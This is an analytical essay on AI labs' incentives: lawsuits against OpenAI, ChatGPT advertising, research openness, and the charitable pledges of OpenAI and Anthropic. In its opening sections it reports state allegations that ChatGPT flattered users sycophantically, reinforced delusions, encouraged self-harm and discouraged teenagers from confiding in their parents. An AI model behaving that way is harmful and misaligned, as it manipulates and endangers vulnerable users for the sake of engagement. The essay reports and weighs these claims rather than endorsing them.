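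On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately under their consumer protection laws. They allege that ChatGPT has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged users to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled the public about the chatbot's safety. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT has sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents or friends. The states want courts to make OpenAI change the product and pay penalties. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of their demands go well beyond children's safety and would restrict self-improving AI until developers can show that it shares human values.

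The states still have to prove these allegations. The one most relevant to OpenAI's motives is that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. PPC Land reports that Florida's complaint describes GPT-4o's sycophancy in 2025 as a designed feature. OpenAI's account supports part of this claim, because the company deliberately trained the model on users' approval, but it says the flattery was an accident. ChatGPT also had no ads in April 2025, so an extra hour with a free user cost OpenAI money. The company could still have wanted the extra use, because investors pay for growth. Internal messages about the release would be the best evidence of what its managers wanted, and the lawsuits may make some of them public.

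OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". Its reply to Florida, quoted in Sky News' *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI* (2026), listed a tool that predicts users' ages, a more protective version for minors and anyone whose age is uncertain, and parental controls. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August. Treating users of uncertain age as minors must annoy some adult customers, so this protection has a commercial cost, although OpenAI introduced it after bereaved parents had begun to sue.

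The company also says that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information or other productive purposes. This is useful evidence that the typical teenager isn't hooked, but it is much less reassuring about the heaviest users. If 99 teenagers in a hundred spent 12 minutes a day on ChatGPT and the other spent five hours, the average would still be just under 15 minutes. Nor does productive use rule out emotional reliance, since a teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework may also confide in it at night.

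OpenAI says it wants rules for the whole industry and "not just one company". That is reasonable, because a company whose chatbot tells teenagers to take a break may lose them to a competitor whose chatbot doesn't. But OpenAI can describe its own product honestly without an industry-wide rule, and the states accuse it of failing to do so.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that every suing state except Arizona has a Republican attorney general, and that 42 attorneys general joined the 2023 litigation against Meta. But Democrats share these concerns. New York and California are leading an investigation into how OpenAI treats vulnerable users, including its efforts to keep them engaged, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that the Federal Trade Commission has also demanded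 documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safeguards.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

In 2024 Altman told a Harvard audience that ads combined with AI were "uniquely unsettling" to him, and called ads "a last resort" for OpenAI (The Irish Times, *What do ads on ChatGPT tell us about the AI race?*, 2026). He said ads "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives" with the company's (Tubefilter, *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a "last resort" business model*, 2026). By mid-2025 he was "not totally against" them (The Keyword).

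OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it planned to show ads in ChatGPT, and began showing them to adults in the United States on 9 February. The ads appear for free users and for people on the cheapest subscription, which costs $8 a month. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) made several promises, which OpenAI says it still keeps.

| Promise | How it works in practice |
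|---|---|
| Ads don't influence answers | A separate system chooses the ads |
| Advertisers can't see conversations | They get totals of views and clicks, but OpenAI uses the conversation, and sometimes past ones, to choose ads |
| No ads for under-18s | OpenAI relies on the age a user gives or the age it predicts |
| No ads near health, mental health or politics | Automated checks screen out unsuitable conversations |
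| Users can always avoid ads | They can buy a dearer subscription or accept fewer free messages |

The Next Web notes in *OpenAI is bringing ChatGPT ads to 31 European countries* that the privacy promises are stated principles, not audited facts. The promise about health also depends on which conversations OpenAI counts as being about health. Its advertisers include WeightWatchers, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). A diet company's ad seems harmless beside a request for dinner recipes, but potentially harmful when the person asking is afraid to eat.

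EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how OpenAI separates ads from answers. One system writes the answer, while another turns the conversation into search queries, finds possible ads and uses a language model to nominate candidates. This makes it plausible that advertisers can't buy a sentence in an answer. But advertising could still influence answers more gradually. If OpenAI tested two versions of a model and kept the one that earned more from ads, the answers would change even though the two systems remained separate. OpenAI's promise not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT reduces this risk, but a version could also earn more by steering conversations toward shopping.

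Advertising may give OpenAI a stronger incentive to encourage purchases than to prolong conversations. Ads that pay for each view reward long conversations, but OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that most campaigns now pay by the click or bid for outcomes such as sales. A ten-minute conversation about choosing a mattress may therefore earn OpenAI more than a three-hour one about a breakup. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes a test, begun in September, of Sponsored Agents, which are chatbots that businesses pay for and users can talk to after clicking an ad. These agents don't change ChatGPT's own answers, but a user who is used to confiding in ChatGPT may forget that the agent works for the seller.

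OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly. By the end of August, ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, and by 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* puts the number of countries with ads at 89, though The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83. Still, a year of revenue at that rate would equal only about a day and a half of Meta's advertising revenue. It is also well short of the $2.5 billion that OpenAI forecast for the end of 2026, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*. The same article notes that people use ChatGPT to work through medical decisions and relationship problems. The shortfall gives OpenAI a reason to reconsider keeping ads out of the conversations it has excluded.

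### The case for ads, and what rivals chose

More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, and most pay nothing. In Tom's Guide's *People want to use a lot of AI*, Altman defends the ads by saying that many users "want to use a lot of AI" without paying. Many others can't pay. A student in a poor country may be unable to afford $8 a month, and a chatbot with a labelled ad for a grocery delivery service is far better than no chatbot. Estimates of consumer surplus suggest that free users get a lot of value from these tools, so a lab that wants AI to benefit everyone has a good reason to keep the tools free.

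So far, ads have paid for little of the free access. At the August rate, they earned about $1 a year for each weekly user. In *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights links OpenAI's change of mind about ads to internal documents that projected a loss of $14 billion in 2026. Ads at $1 billion a year would cover about 7% of that, so free access still depends mostly on investors and paying customers. The argument that ads support free access is about a future in which investors stop covering the losses, and it will be stronger if ads earn enough to replace their money.

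Other companies have made different choices about advertising, mostly in line with how they already make money. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose which ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. Google puts ads around AI-written answers in its search engine, though Demis Hassabis said in January that it had no plans to put them in its Gemini app. Anthropic promised in February to keep ads out of Claude. Altman replied that Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people, while OpenAI wants to reach billions who can't afford a subscription. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, so it gives up much less revenue by keeping this promise than OpenAI would. Google could also afford to keep ads out of Gemini while its search engine made the money.

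Both sides can use Google's history. Its founders wrote in 1998 that search engines funded by advertising would tend to favor advertisers over users, as Ara (2025) recalls. They then built the largest business of that kind. Google gave billions of people an excellent free service, but it also filled more and more of its results pages with ads. Its founders' early doubts didn't prevent this, so Altman's doubts are unlikely to restrain OpenAI for long.

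If ads turn a company against its users, as Altman said in 2024, OpenAI chose money over its mission when it decided to sell them. If they keep AI free for people who would otherwise go without, as he has also said, the decision served both. I think there was a real conflict, because OpenAI could have offered a smaller free service without ads and grown more slowly.

OpenAI gives up revenue by keeping ads away from teenagers and from conversations about illness or despair. The loss is probably modest, since few brands want their ads beside a conversation about despair and regulators are watching. Keeping the limits while missing its revenue targets would be a more serious test of OpenAI's commitment. The company could also make its promise about time spent more credible by publishing how long free users, both the average and the heaviest, talked to ChatGPT before and after it introduced ads.

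## Who receives the research and the money?

Most people notice an AI lab's free chatbot, but the company can change or withdraw it at any time. Published research is harder to take back, because students and rival labs can keep using a method after its release, whatever the lab decides later. We can judge a lab's promise to benefit everyone by looking at what research it shares and who gets its profits.

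### AlphaFold and its successors

Google DeepMind has given away AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Proteins are chains of molecules that fold up, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take years, whereas AlphaFold 2 could predict many in minutes. In July 2021 DeepMind published the method and the code. With the European Bioinformatics Institute, it also opened a database of predictions that is free to use, including for drug companies. The database started with about 350,000 predictions and grew to more than 200 million the following year.

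By late 2025 DeepMind counted more than 3 million AlphaFold users in over 190 countries, including at least a million in low- and middle-income countries. It also cites an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which found that researchers using AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. This is a better measure than the number of users, which includes people who looked up one protein and never returned. But ambitious and well-funded scientists may have adopted AlphaFold first, and they would have submitted more structures anyway. DeepMind's estimate that the database may have saved hundreds of millions of years of research is much less useful, because it assumes that scientists would otherwise have determined most of the 200 million structures experimentally, when they would never have attempted most of them.

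DeepMind could have charged drug companies for access to AlphaFold, so it gave up potential revenue by sharing it for free. But Google wasn't selling drugs in 2021, and AlphaFold brought the lab prestige, including a share of a Nobel Prize. DeepMind had itself used free data to train AlphaFold, about 170,000 protein structures that scientists, many of them publicly funded, had deposited in a public archive over half a century.

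DeepMind was less generous with AlphaFold 3, which it developed with Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. The new system can also predict how a protein binds to DNA and to small molecules such as drugs. The two companies described it in *Nature* in May 2024 without releasing the code. Scientists could use a free website, which at first allowed ten predictions a day, but they could not use it for commercial work or to test new drug candidates. More than a thousand people signed a letter complaining that nobody could check the results properly. DeepMind released the code that November and let academics apply for the trained model.

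| System | What outsiders received | Commercial use by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, 2021 | Method, code, trained model and database | Allowed, for the trained model since 2022 |
| AlphaFold 3, 2024 | Method and limited website; six months later, code, and the trained model for academics | Forbidden |
| Isomorphic's drug design engine, 2026 | A report on its accuracy | Only through a deal with Isomorphic |

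Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's work on science, told *Nature* that the lab had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery. This was an unusually plain admission that the two aims conflicted. In January 2024, Isomorphic had signed deals with Eli Lilly and Novartis that paid $82.5 million upfront and could pay up to $2.9 billion more. Releasing AlphaFold 3 for free would have given every other drug company part of what Lilly and Novartis were paying for.

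The best defence of Isomorphic is that turning a predicted structure into a drug takes years of trials, which investors won't pay for unless they can expect to profit from the drug. However, a patent on the drug would protect those investors even if everyone could use the model that helped to find it. Keeping the model private instead protects Isomorphic's head start in looking for drugs. Isomorphic hasn't yet brought a drug to market, so it is too early to tell whether patients will gain more from its head start than they lost from other scientists' delay. The delay may have been short, because MIT researchers released a comparable model in November 2024 that anyone could use commercially.

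### Why labs publish less

Labs share research partly because it helps them hire. In January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI opened, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk that it would be "totally OK to not share the science" as the lab got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, for recruitment. Scientists build careers on their publications, so a lab that forbids publishing has to offer something else, usually money, which the labs could afford as they got richer.

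The labs also had more to lose by publishing. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and had made publishing harder in general. One of the lab's researchers said they couldn't imagine it releasing the transformer paper now. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to advancing AI research and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

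A six-month wait before publishing doesn't deprive the public of much. Labs release new models every few months, so the wait mainly stops rivals from copying an idea while it is new. It might even serve the mission if competition makes AI more dangerous, as Hassabis thinks, because publishing a faster way to train models helps every lab compete.

But this argument covers only research that makes models more capable. A lab worried about the race should still publish its safety research, including findings that embarrass it, while a lab protecting its sales would withhold that too. By that standard, the most troubling part of the Financial Times report is one employee's claim that DeepMind had stopped a paper showing Gemini to be less capable or less safe than its rivals. The same employee said DeepMind had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT, for fear of looking hostile. A person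 close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers about security flaws. If the employee was right, customers lost information they could have used to choose a safer product, and DeepMind can't justify that by citing the race.

### Meta closes its models

For about two years, Meta was the most open of the big American developers. From July 2023 it let almost anyone download its Llama models and run them on their own computers. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that open models would spread AI's benefits more widely, but he also explained that releasing them suited Meta, because its business wasn't selling access to models and it gained if outside programmers improved the tools it used.

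He was more cautious in his July 2025 essay on superintelligence, writing that new safety concerns meant Meta would have to be careful about what it released. In April 2026 Meta's new superintelligence lab released its first model, Muse Spark. People could not download it, though the company said it hoped to open later versions.

The safety concerns may be sincere. Once people have copied a model, the company can't recall it or stop them from removing its safeguards. But the change also suited Meta's business. Chinese labs had learned from Llama, Llama 4 had disappointed programmers, and Meta was spending so heavily on researchers and data centres that it wanted a product its rivals couldn't copy. Both openness in 2023 and secrecy in 2026 served Meta's commercial interest, so neither decision is good evidence of what Zuckerberg values.

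The public did lose some independence from Meta. A hospital that downloaded Llama can keep using it even if Meta raises its prices or dislikes what the hospital does with it, whereas a user of Zuckerberg's proposed free superintelligence would depend on Meta's computers and terms. If he wants to balance power by giving everyone their own superintelligence, letting people download and keep the model would do that better than giving them accounts.

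Meta also shrank FAIR, the fundamental research lab that had done most to earn the company its reputation for openness. FAIR had published its work since 2013 under Yann LeCun, one of the field's best-known scientists. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs across its AI division, including some at FAIR, but spared the new team building its most advanced models. LeCun left soon afterwards to start his own company. Meta was spending record sums on AI, so it had the money for open science, although it was entitled to decide that a research group wasn't worth its cost.

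### Papers, computing power and people

Counts of published papers give a rough idea of what the labs share. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five large developers and six American universities. About one in eight concerned safety or reliability. The companies' safety papers increasingly dealt with training and testing a model before release. They paid less attention to what happens afterwards, and the researchers found large gaps on health care, finance and addictive features. Only the companies could tell the public much about these subjects, because they have the best data on how people use their products. These subjects are also the most likely to interest lawyers suing the companies.

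Figures for computing power would be more revealing because it is expensive and a lab has to choose how to use it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on serving users. But the research figure includes every experiment that might improve the next product. The labs don't regularly publish how much computing goes to safety or to science with no customer, which is one reason outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI kept its promise to give its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power.

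Researchers also take knowledge with them when they move. Besides John Jumper, Nolan names two AlphaFold veterans who left for Anthropic in 2026, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel. A Google spokesperson told her that people often change jobs in the industry and that the company was still attracting researchers aligned with DeepMind's mission. The AlphaFold database stays free regardless of who employs its creators, but anything they discover next will belong to Anthropic. Anthropic publishes a lot of safety research but has never let the public download Claude's weights.

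Jeff Dean's new public benefit corporation might be more open. He founded it with Sanjay Ghemawat, another longtime Google engineer, according to Rediff's *Alphabet Realigns AI Leadership To Accelerate AGI Development* (2026). But the legal form doesn't oblige a company to publish anything, and Alphabet will share in the profits as an investor. Dean could remove some of the doubt by committing now to free licences for academics, before the company discovers anything so valuable that it would be reluctant to license it for free.

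### The OpenAI Foundation's first grants

OpenAI's nonprofit had little to give away for years. Its spending fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI set up its for-profit business (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). In 2024, the nonprofit made $7.6 million in grants and received $4,433 in contributions.

The 2025 restructuring made it the largest charity in the United States by assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which excerpts a New York Times report on its latest tax filing, breaks down its interest in OpenAI at the end of 2025. It held about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to shares worth another $26.8 billion. It gave away about $41 million that year, so its giving as a share of its assets was

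$41 million ÷ $167 billion ≈ 0.025%

This is like someone with $100,000 giving $25, though the comparison is unfair because the Foundation only received its stake in late October. It began 2025 with about $14 million and gave away almost three times that amount. It also couldn't simply spend the $167 billion. Vox's *OpenAI accidentally built one of the world’s richest charities. Now what?* (2026) points out that most of the Foundation's wealth is in shares of a private company, which are hard to sell.

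The 2026 record is a fairer test. In March, the Foundation's chair announced that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year (Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). By early December, it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report that also draws on The New York Times. The Foundation seems to have reached its target early, at least in approvals.

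| Grants | Amount | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Community fund, December 2025 | $40.5 million | 208 American community groups |
| Community fund, second round | $9.5 million | Health and local journalism organisations |
| Alzheimer's research, 2026 | More than $100 million | Six research institutions |
| Community fund, October 2026 | $50 million | 163 American nonprofits |

The first two rows come from the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, the third from Trefethen's *AI for Alzheimer's*, and the last from the Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). Some of the money has gone to work that a profit-seeking company would probably neglect. The grantee Every Cure uses AI to score about 3,000 approved drugs against some 18,500 diseases. Drug companies have little reason to look for new uses for a drug once its patent has expired, because anyone can sell it. The October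 grants also let recipients choose any AI product or none, so they aren't a hidden way to recruit ChatGPT customers.

However, the community grants all stayed in the United States, even though the mission is to benefit all of humanity. A farmer in Malawi, for example, has so far received little noticeable benefit from the Foundation. A treatment for Alzheimer's would help people everywhere, and the Foundation says it wants to work on neglected diseases that kill many people.

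The Foundation has also promised $25 billion for curing diseases and preparing society for AI, without saying when it will spend the money. The $1 billion approved in 2026 includes community grants, which don't count toward that commitment. Even if all of it counted, it would be 4% of the total, and the rest would take another 24 years at that rate.

Not For Private Gain complains that $1 billion is less than 1% of the Foundation's assets, whereas the law requires private foundations to distribute about 5% a year. That rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which isn't legally a private foundation, but 5% of $167 billion would be more than $8 billion. I think the Foundation was right not to spend that much in its first year. It made its first full-time hires in March and was later still recruiting for more than 20 roles, including one to run its grant operations. A new charity that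 gave away $8 billion with so few staff would probably waste a lot of it.

The same pace of spending will be harder to defend in 2027. Not For Private Gain notes that Sam Altman expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Waiting can make sense for a charity whose investments are growing. If the shares rose by 20% a year, $1 billion would become about $2.5 billion in five years. That might buy more Alzheimer's research, but a system for detecting engineered viruses is far more useful before the first outbreak than after it. If Altman is right about AGI, the Foundation should fund AI resilience first and spend that money quickly.

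The choice of recipients has raised suspicions too. In June the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain points out that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appear to have supported it from their business budgets. If OpenAI's business would otherwise have paid, the Foundation's money saved OpenAI's shareholders an expense. Vox found that several of the first grantees belonged to a coalition that had criticised OpenAI's restructuring. The Foundation may, to its credit, have been willing to fund its critics, or it may have hoped to soften their criticism. The grants came with no conditions, so the groups remain free to criticise OpenAI, but those that want a second grant may hesitate to do so.

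### What Anthropic's founders have promised

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, though the company, unlike OpenAI, has no charity that owns a quarter of it. At the offer price of $83 a share, the pledged equity would be worth about $112 billion, more than four times the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment, and each founder would keep about $4 billion.

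Nothing public suggests that the pledge is legally binding. American courts sometimes enforce a promise to a particular charity, especially if the charity has spent money because of it, but a general promise to give gives nobody an obvious right to sue. The founders could remove the doubt by transferring the shares irrevocably to a foundation, and would still control Anthropic. Restrictions on shares after a listing may be a good reason to wait a few months, but not several years.

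Other billionaires' promises are a discouraging precedent. The Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010, asks the very rich to give away at least half of their total wealth by the time they die. In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank, judged that only one couple of the surviving original signatories had done so. Many of the others had given generously, but their fortunes grew faster than they gave. Anthropic's founders could have the same difficulty if its shares keep rising, although a pledge of 80% of their equity is easier to check than the Giving Pledge.

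The pledge is still some evidence about the founders' motives. People who only wanted to be rich wouldn't publicly promise to give away four-fifths of their fortunes, because breaking the promise would be humiliating. The pledge is weaker evidence about how they will run the company. In 2015 Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan pledged 99% of their Facebook shares to good causes over their lifetimes, a larger proportion than Anthropic's founders have promised. But few people would cite this as proof that Facebook puts the public first.

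The pledge may not reduce the pressure to protect the share price. If Anthropic delays a model and its shares fall by 10%, a founder's stake loses about $2 billion in value. For a founder who intends to keep the pledge, $400 million of that is her own loss, and the other $1.6 billion would have gone to charity. If she planned to spend that money on malaria, she has an unselfish reason to dislike the delay.

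### Can later giving make up for harm?

Defenders of the labs can argue that profits will eventually fulfil the mission even if the products do only moderate good. On this view, OpenAI should become as valuable as it can, because about a quarter of any increase in its value goes to its Foundation, which can spend it on people whom markets don't serve. For example, an advertising agency's subscription could help to pay for a vaccine. This is an appealing answer to the problem that a company earns nothing by saving the lives of people without money.

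The argument works when the business does little harm. Suppose a decision would add $1 billion to OpenAI's value. With a 26% stake, the Foundation gains $260 million. If each dollar of its grants does $3 worth of good, the public gains $780 million, apart from whatever users gain from the product. The decision is still bad for humanity if it does more than $780 million of harm to other people. In general, if the charity owns a share *s*, each dollar it gives does *k* dollars' worth of good, and the decision adds *V* to the company's value, giving makes up for a harm *H* only if

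*skV* > *H*

The 2025 restructuring changed *s*. Under the old caps on investors' returns, the nonprofit's share would have approached 100% if OpenAI became extremely successful. The Foundation now owns about a quarter of the company and has a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain accepts that the change let the Foundation start spending sooner. But the public gave up most of its claim on the wealth if AGI creates more of it than any company ever has, which is the outcome OpenAI talks about most. Critics quoted by Vox doubt that the Foundation's gifts can make up for that.

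Even a very large *k* wouldn't cover the worst risks. If the Foundation spent its entire $167 billion and every dollar did $10 worth of good, the total would be $1.67 trillion, about a sixth of the damage from the $10 trillion accident in the earlier example. Money also can't always reach the people who were harmed. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to kill himself, a grant for Alzheimer's research doesn't compensate his parents. And a donor chooses whom to help, while the people a company harms have usually had no say.

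Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor who studies nonprofits, told Beaty that people tend to focus on whether OpenAI's wealth serves a charitable purpose. He thinks it matters just as much whether the product itself serves humanity as OpenAI's founders envisioned. The mission's wording supports him, because in it OpenAI promises that AGI will benefit everyone. A tobacco company that gave all its profits to hospitals could not claim that its cigarettes benefit everyone.

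Large gifts can also make it harder to be careful. A 1% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the Foundation about $1.7 billion, more than it planned to spend in its first full year of grants. The restructuring agreements forbid directors to weigh shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions, but because the Foundation is a charity as well as a shareholder, a director could persuade herself that delaying a model would take money from Alzheimer's patients and that the mission requires releasing it. Catherine Bracy, who runs the nonprofit TechEquity, told Vox that the Foundation and the company are "never going to make a decision that is bad for the company".

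OpenAI filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, according to Inside Philanthropy, though it hasn't settled the timing. A listing would make the Foundation's ordinary shares much easier to sell. The Foundation has the power to choose OpenAI's directors through a separate class of stock, so it could sell most of its ordinary shares over several years and keep control. Selling would give it cash for its grants and less reason to worry about the share price when its safety committee wants to delay a model.
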